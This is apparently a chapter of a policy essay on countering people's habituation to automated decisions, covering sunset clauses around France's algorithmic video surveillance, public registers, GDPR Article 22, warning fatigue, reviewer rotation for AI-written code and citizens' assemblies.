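The council in Ruth's town approved sixty updates without ever having to decide whether software should run the town's services. A law could have required the council to vote on that question every five years, or to publish a list of everything the software decided. It could also have barred the software from refusing anyone a benefit. Hardly anyone has tested whether such measures counter habituation, so most of the evidence comes from their use for other purposes.

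### Making someone decide again

When a power is about to expire under a sunset clause, people who want to keep it have to defend it, and those who had stopped noticing it are reminded that it exists. Without an end date, a temporary measure can outlast its purpose because nobody gets round to stopping it. Hartzog and colleagues mention Canada's Covid Alert app, which the government left running after the public lost access to the PCR tests the app depended on.

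Some measures do expire, as the American ban on assault weapons did. Section 215 of the Patriot Act, which the National Security Agency had once used to collect Americans' phone records in bulk, lapsed in March 2020. But Congress had passed it in 2001 with an end date of 2005 and renewed it several times.

In 2023 the French parliament authorized algorithmic video surveillance as an experiment at large sporting and cultural events, with the 2024 Paris Olympics in mind. The software analyses footage from public cameras and alerts security staff to certain situations, such as a crowd surge or an abandoned bag.

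| Date | What happened | End date of the experiment |
| --- | --- | --- |
| May 2023 | Parliament authorizes the experiment | 31 March 2025 |
| Early 2025 | Parliament extends it in a law on transport security | March 2027 |
| April 2025 | The Constitutional Council strikes out the extension | 31 March 2025, already past |
| First half of 2026 | Parliament revives it in a law on the 2030 Winter Olympics | 31 December 2027 |
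| July 2026 | Parliament extends and widens it in a law on public order | 31 December 2030 |

The government proposed the first extension in the Assemblée nationale's *Amendement n° 237 (Rect)*. It would have let the experiment run until the end of 2027 and moved the deadline for an evaluation report from December 2024 to September 2027. Parliament instead adopted an end date of March 2027. The Constitutional Council, which reviews laws for compliance with the constitution, struck down the extension because it had no link to transport security. La Quadrature du Net (2025), a digital rights group that opposes the surveillance, cited that ruling in a later case. The experiment therefore lapsed on procedural grounds, without anyone deciding that it should end.

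When the government tried again, deputies at both ends of the political spectrum objected. *Amendement n° CL45* (Guitton, Bordes and colleagues, 2025) would have ended the experiment a year earlier, while Nilor, Nosbé and colleagues wanted to ban the technology everywhere. Neither group succeeded. In December 2025, the deputy steering the bill told the Assemblée nationale's law committee that the trial had been too short to show what the technology could do, but that an experiment shouldn't continue indefinitely. The new end date was more than two years before the Winter Olympics covered by the bill.

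A few months later the government asked for three more years. In June 2026 the committee deleted the extension, adopting proposals from K/Bidi and Faucillon (*Amendement n° CL513*, 2026) and from the Socialist group. The government moved to restore it, according to the Assemblée nationale's papers, and Parliament passed it in July. The Constitutional Council upheld most of the law on 14 August, according to RTL's *Une "intransigeance avec la délinquance"* (2026). Parliament had approved the experiment for 22 months. It will now end more than seven and a half years after it began, unless Parliament extends it again.

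The last renewal also covered more places. Under the final text in the Sénat's records, police can use the software around public buildings that the interior minister lists as permanently at risk. For those buildings, the text let an authorization last as long as the permit for the cameras. La Quadrature du Net's *Loi RIPOST adoptée* (2026) describes authorizations of up to three months, which officials can renew for as long as the threat lasts.

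La Quadrature du Net calls this a strategy of small steps that prevents any real public debate. The amendments suggest there was a debate, at least in Parliament, and that the sunset clause caused much of it. Deputies who disliked the technology in 2023 had several more chances to vote against it. It is also unclear whether anyone became habituated, since many deputies who voted for the extensions may have wanted the technology from the start.

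The clause also failed to make renewal depend on results, because the results were inconclusive. A committee of the Sénat found them too limited and patchy to justify either keeping the system permanently or abandoning it, and leaned towards an extension. In February 2026 a deputy quoted the evaluation as finding that performance varied with the task and was still uncertain for crowd movements (Assemblée nationale's *2e séance du 2 février 2026* (2026)). In *Amendement n° CL318*, the Socialists Vicot, Saulignac and colleagues argued that the evaluations showed the system plainly didn't work. A sunset clause is meant to put the burden of proof on those who want to keep a power, but in France inconclusive results became a reason to extend the trial.

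Lawmakers could prevent this by setting the conditions for renewal at the start. They might require the software to find at least eight out of ten abandoned bags, with no more than one false alarm an hour. If the software had not met these conditions by the end date, or if nobody had measured its performance, the power would lapse. Parliament could still override the conditions, but it would have to do so openly.

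End dates also don't stop a practice from spreading to other settings. Some French shops already use software that watches customers for signs of theft, although La Quadrature du Net says the courts and the data protection regulator have found it illegal. The Assemblée nationale's *Proposition de loi visant à encadrer l'utilisation par les commerçants* (2026) would permit it. In an Assemblée nationale report, the deputy responsible for the bill presented it as continuing what Parliament had done for the Olympics. The bill passed its first reading in February as another experiment but has since stalled, and negotiators from the two houses kept a similar proposal out of the July law.

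The main drawback of sunset clauses is that they take up lawmakers' time. The text that Parliament voted on in July contained at least four other experiments, including front-facing cameras on trains and body cameras for private security guards. If dozens of powers come up for renewal every year, lawmakers may get used to renewing them.

### Keeping the starting point in view

A renewal vote is more useful if the people voting know what their predecessors agreed to, and public registers of automated decisions can help with this. Amsterdam and Helsinki launched registers in 2020 that describe the algorithms the cities use and what each one is for. Britain made a similar register compulsory for government departments in early 2024, but in November the Guardian reported that no department had added an entry since then. Departments began to publish more entries the following month.

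A register of this kind is cheap, and although few residents are likely to read it, it can still help if a journalist or an opposition councillor does. To counter a shifting baseline, it also has to keep its old entries. If it showed only what the software does today, Sam, who grew up with the town's system, could not use it to learn what people used to decide.

Registers are weakest where governments want secrecy. The French text of July 2026 also let intelligence officers run software over number-plate records to look for suspicious journeys. Under the text, a decree sets out what the software searches for, but the government will not publish that decree. The public learns only whether the data protection regulator's opinion was favourable.

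Laws could also require organizations to describe a system's effects before they introduce it. *Regulating Mass Surveillance as Privacy Pollution* (Froomkin, 2015) proposes "privacy impact notices", modelled on the environmental impact statements that American agencies have had to write since 1970 for projects such as dams and motorways. Anyone planning mass surveillance in or through a public space would have to publish the plan and analyse its effects on privacy. People could sue if the disclosure was incomplete, which might delay the project.

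Froomkin compares surveillance to pollution because the people who collect the data benefit while others suffer much of the harm. He expects the public notices he proposes to work partly by changing developers' plans before any notice is read, since a developer who has to describe a system publicly has a reason to make it less intrusive. The notices would also add to knowledge about privacy harms, which lawmakers would need before they could regulate data collection more strictly. He would exempt some projects so that harmless ones aren't delayed.

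Environmental law has also addressed harms that build up in small steps. For decades, federal regulations required agencies to consider cumulative impacts, which could come from "individually minor but collectively significant actions". An agency assessing one more factory on a river was supposed to consider the factories already there. If the council in Ruth's town had followed such a rule, the report on the sixtieth update would have described the combined effect of all sixty.

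Impact statements are slow and expensive, though. The White House office in charge of them found in 2020 that a full environmental statement took four and a half years on average. In 2025 it withdrew its regulations, including the older guidance on cumulative impacts. A statement on a software update could be much shorter, but vendors release updates every few weeks, so a council would probably have to cover each year's updates in one statement.

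A simpler measure is to make every review use the same baseline year. Britain's Climate Change Act measures cuts in emissions against 1990, so a government can't make its record look better by comparing this year with last year. A company could review its hiring software the same way. If the share of applicants whom no person considers rose by eight percentage points a year, the fifth review would report a rise of 40 points instead of eight.

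Nobody seems to have tested whether such a review would make managers more likely to object. The experiments with frozen lakes suggest that presentation affects how large people think a change is, but they did not measure whether people acted on it. A fixed starting point can also mislead if people treat it as an ideal. The recruiters who read every application in the first year may have been tired or prejudiced, so the review should also include evidence of their mistakes.

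### Limits that do not depend on what people expect

Registers and renewals depend on people objecting once they see how much has changed. If habituation has weakened their objections, they may look at the whole record and approve. Hartzog and colleagues therefore want some limits that hold even when the public has stopped caring.

Hartzog and colleagues criticize a plan by the legal scholar Andrew Ferguson to "future-proof" American privacy law. Ferguson would have courts ask, for example, whether a technology tracks people, combines large amounts of data or keeps data permanently. Hartzog and colleagues like these principles but think courts would step in only when a technology was bad enough on several of them. Judges use the same phones and doorbells as everyone else, so their sense of what is bad enough will shift as well.

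A threshold can also move after a court sets it. In *Maryland v. King* (2013), the Supreme Court let police take DNA from people they arrest for serious offences. Justice Scalia warned in his dissent that the limit to serious offences would not last.

Hartzog and colleagues recommend three other kinds of rule:

- **Collective rules** protect groups and not just the person who complains, since discrimination may show up only across thousands of people. Courts could count harm to a community as a reason to hear a case.
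- **Design rules** apply to the tools themselves. A law against spying in bathrooms has little effect on someone who can cheaply buy a camera disguised as a hook, so lawmakers could restrict the sale of such cameras.
- **Bans** rule out a practice altogether. Laws that only require a procedure, such as a consent form, tend to make the practice look legitimate once someone has followed the procedure.

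The third argument fits Ruth's town well. A council that fills in the right form for each of sixty updates can reasonably say it followed the rules. But design rules and bans have problems too. Hartzog and colleagues praise California's 2022 law on designing online services for children, but a federal judge blocked it in 2023, before it took effect, ruling that it probably violated the right to free speech.

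The best-known fixed limit on delegated decisions is Article 22 of the General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR), the European Union's main privacy law. It gives people the right not to be subject to a decision based solely on automated processing that has legal or similarly significant effects on them. Companies can make such decisions only if the person explicitly consents, a law allows it, or a contract makes it necessary. If they rely on consent or a contract, they must let the person contest the decision and have a human review it.

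Article 22 applies whether or not people expect a human decision. Legal limits on automated decisions are also older than most people's experience of such decisions. In 1978, France barred judges from basing a ruling on an automated profile of someone's personality, and a 1995 European directive contained an early version of Article 22.

Article 22 of the GDPR restricts significant decisions based "solely" on automated processing, so a company could have a recruiter click "approve" on every rejection and argue that a person had decided. In a 2023 case about the German credit agency SCHUFA, the EU's Court of Justice closed part of this gap. It ruled that producing a credit score can itself count as an automated decision if a lender draws strongly on the score. The court also treated Article 22 as a general prohibition, so people don't have to invoke it to be protected, which helps those who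 are too resigned to complain.

Britain kept Article 22 when it left the EU but replaced it through the Data (Use and Access) Act 2025. Since February 2026, British organizations have been able to take most significant decisions automatically without consent, a contract or a special law. They must tell people about the decision and let them comment on it, contest it and ask for human involvement. Stricter rules remain for decisions that use sensitive data, such as information about health or religion.

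British employers used to need a special justification before letting software reject applicants on its own. Now they can do so by default, and applicants have to challenge the rejection afterwards. The recruiter's software changed in the same way when it began to send invitations unless someone stopped it. If the software wrongly rejects 50 good applicants, and 2% of rejected applicants ask for a person to look again, only one of the 50 would get a second look.

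The Act also defines a decision as solely automated if no person had "meaningful" involvement in it, and a recruiter's click without reading should not count. But ministers can specify by regulation what counts as meaningful. They could therefore widen the range of acceptable delegation in small steps, although Parliament would have to approve each set of regulations.

In November 2025 the European Commission proposed a smaller change to Article 22 as part of a package called the Digital Omnibus. Companies can currently rely on the contract exception only if the automated decision is necessary. The proposal would let them rely on it even if a person could have made the decision, which is true of most hiring and lending. The European Parliament and the member states' governments have to agree on a text, and the change does not seem to have become law by December 2026.

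Neither revision is good evidence of habituation, because both governments mainly wanted to simplify the rules and help businesses, and in 2024 most Europeans still disliked the use of digital technology to select job applicants. The revisions do show that a legislature can loosen a fixed limit even while the public objects. But each change had to go through a published bill that opponents could read and vote against. Those who think the harm lies in people never making a decision would see that as an improvement on sixty unnoticed updates.

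Courts and regulators can also enforce a fixed limit without asking how people feel about it. According to a ruling by the Conseil d'État, France's highest administrative court, the data protection regulator found that the law did not allow an algorithm to monitor school entrances for intruders. The regulator did not have to determine whether parents had got used to cameras. The new French law might change this for some schools, if the minister adds them to the list of at-risk buildings.

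Outright bans now cover a few uses of AI. Since February 2025, the EU's AI Act has banned building facial recognition databases by collecting faces indiscriminately from the internet, as Clearview did. American bans on facial recognition have been less durable. Virginia stopped most local police from using it in 2021 and lifted the ban in 2022. New Orleans passed a ban in December 2020 and relaxed it in July 2022. Supporters of these reversals pointed to violent crime, and a year or so is too short for much habituation to a technology the police weren't allowed to use.

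The main drawback of a ban is that it may preserve a mistaken fear. If New York had banned lifts without operators in 1900, the ban would have suited the lifts of that time but not those of 1950. Lawmakers could reduce this risk by putting an end date on the ban as well, so that restrictions come up for review just as new powers do.

### Keeping people attentive

Many laws try to keep people alert by making companies tell them things. The trouble is that people habituate to notices too.

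The best evidence comes from computer security. In 2018 Anthony Vance and colleagues published two experiments on warnings. In one, they scanned people's brains and tracked their eyes while showing them warnings over a five-day working week. People's attention declined as the warnings repeated and partly recovered overnight. Both are classic features of habituation. In the other, people saw warnings about risky permissions when they installed apps on their phones, and heeded them less and less over three weeks.

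In both experiments, attention faded more slowly in participants whose warnings kept changing in appearance, and in the phone experiment they still heeded most of the warnings after three weeks. But neither experiment lasted years, and according to the classic list of habituation's features, even a novel event loses its effect if it is repeated. A varied warning may also get someone to look without helping them judge what they see.

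People heed some warnings much more than others. In 2013 Devdatta Akhawe and Adrienne Porter Felt reported on more than 25 million warnings in Chrome and Firefox. Users ignored about 70% of Chrome's warnings about insecure connections but only about a third of Firefox's. In both browsers, they ignored fewer than a quarter of the warnings about malicious software and fake websites. The browsers' warnings looked different and appeared in different circumstances, so it is hard to say which difference mattered most. But people seem much more likely to heed a warning that is usually right and easy to act on than one that interrupts them for no good reason.

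Research on cookie banners, which ask website visitors to accept tracking, provides less evidence about habituation because most of it compares designs and doesn't follow people over time. In a 2020 experiment, Midas Nouwens and colleagues found that removing the "reject all" button from a banner's first page raised consent by more than 20 percentage points. Refusing had become more work, so the people who consented may still have cared about being tracked. This looks more like resignation than habituation, though people who see several banners a day probably experience some of both.

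The Digital Omnibus would change how often cookie banners appear as well as how they are designed. Websites would have to let people refuse with one click, and could not ask again for six months after a refusal. People could also set their preference once in their browser. AI agents could likewise ask for approval only when an action is hard to undo. Requests would then be rarer and more often worth reading. But whoever decides in advance which actions need approval takes over part of the user's judgement.

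Employers can influence reviewers more directly. Yu and colleagues, who found that programmers approved more AI-written code as they gained experience, recommend three measures but tested none of them. A team can rotate reviewers so that nobody reviews too much of the agents' work, have a second person check long runs of approvals, and show reviewers how their approval rate has changed and which defects turned up later.

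Among the reviewers in their study who handled code from more than one agent, approval rose by about nine or ten percentage points for each of the three agents with enough data. If that is habituation, it carries over from one agent to another, so rotating a reviewer from Copilot's code to Devin's would do little to counter it. Reviewers would instead need a break from all agents' code. The comparison rests on only 75 pairs of reviewers and agents, and approval fell for one other agent.

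The drawback of rotation is that a new reviewer doesn't know where the agent tends to go wrong. The same trade-off exists in financial auditing. American law requires the lead partner on a listed company's audit to step aside after five years, in case they have grown too comfortable with the client, but the replacement has to learn the business from scratch.

Investigating long runs of approvals only works if the threshold suits the job. A reviewer who attentively approves 42% of code would approve ten pieces in a row about once in 6,000 tries, so a run of ten is worth investigating. But if 97% of requests are fine, an attentive reviewer has about a 22% chance of approving the next 50 in a row. Flagging every such run would produce many false alarms, and the people who investigate them might habituate too.

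Planted mistakes avoid that problem. Airports already insert false images of weapons into X-rays of passengers' bags and tell screeners immediately whether they caught them. The images keep screeners expecting threats they would otherwise rarely see, and they show supervisors who is missing them. A company could add a few strong fake applications to those its software has rejected and check whether the recruiter reverses the rejections. The recruiter would lose some time reviewing fake applications, and the company would have to make sure that no planted mistake ever affected a real decision.

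The nearest equivalent for a whole society is a citizens' assembly, in which randomly chosen people study a question over several days and make recommendations. In 2020 the Ada Lovelace Institute brought together 50 members of the British public to consider biometric technology, including facial recognition. They heard from experts and the police, and asked for stronger laws and independent oversight. An assembly like this gives people time to consider a practice they have never thought about or have stopped thinking about.

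Members of a citizens' assembly will have shifting baselines too, so the organizers need to show them how things worked before. An assembly also reaches only its participants, and governments can ignore it. The British government promised a specific law on police facial recognition more than five years after a 50-member assembly reported on the subject. The German-speaking region of Belgium has tried to solve this with a permanent citizens' council, set up in 2019, which chooses topics for new assemblies. If the regional parliament rejects a recommendation, it has to explain why.

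### What each view would support

People who think unchosen habituation is itself a harm have most reason to want renewal votes and citizens' assemblies, because these lead someone to make a decision. The French votes would only partly satisfy them, because each time Parliament decided whether to extend the experiment, it started from what was already in place. In a better vote, lawmakers would consider the whole arrangement as if it were new.

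People who care only about results would think a vote is worth having if it leads to better decisions. They would put more effort into planting mistakes, checking rejected applicants and training staff who could take over from the software. They would also accept a ban where a mistake would be very serious and impossible to undo, such as a ban on letting a weapon choose its own targets in a city. If delegation was working well and a company could easily reverse it, they would see little point in debating it every few years.

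Supporters of the learning view favour trials with clear tests of success, because without such tests people learn little from going slowly. They would worry about bans that outlast the evidence for them, and about warnings that make safe systems look dangerous. A sunset clause could suit them if lawmakers based the decision to renew on how good the results were.

If people are mostly resigned, reminding them of what they have lost could make matters worse. A job applicant who dislikes automated screening already knows about it. She needs a right that is easy to use, or a general prohibition like the one the EU's Court of Justice found in Article 22 of the GDPR, which protects her even if she never complains. Rules that let a trade union or regulator bring a case on behalf of everyone the software rejected would also help her.

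All four groups could accept a fairly modest combination of measures. The recruiter's company would keep a dated list of every power the software has gained, and once a year someone independent would check a sample of its decisions, including rejections that nobody had challenged. The results would go to a manager with the authority to remove any of those powers, who would have to state in writing whether the software should keep each one. This would take a few days' work a year. The company could learn from the results and would regularly reconsider what the software is allowed to do, and an applicant's objection could reach someone able to act on it.

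They would still disagree about what should happen if the manager never replied. Anyone who thinks silence is the problem would want the software to lose its powers until somebody answered. A supporter of the learning view might let it carry on if the sample looked good, since switching off a working system just because nobody had signed off would hurt applicants.
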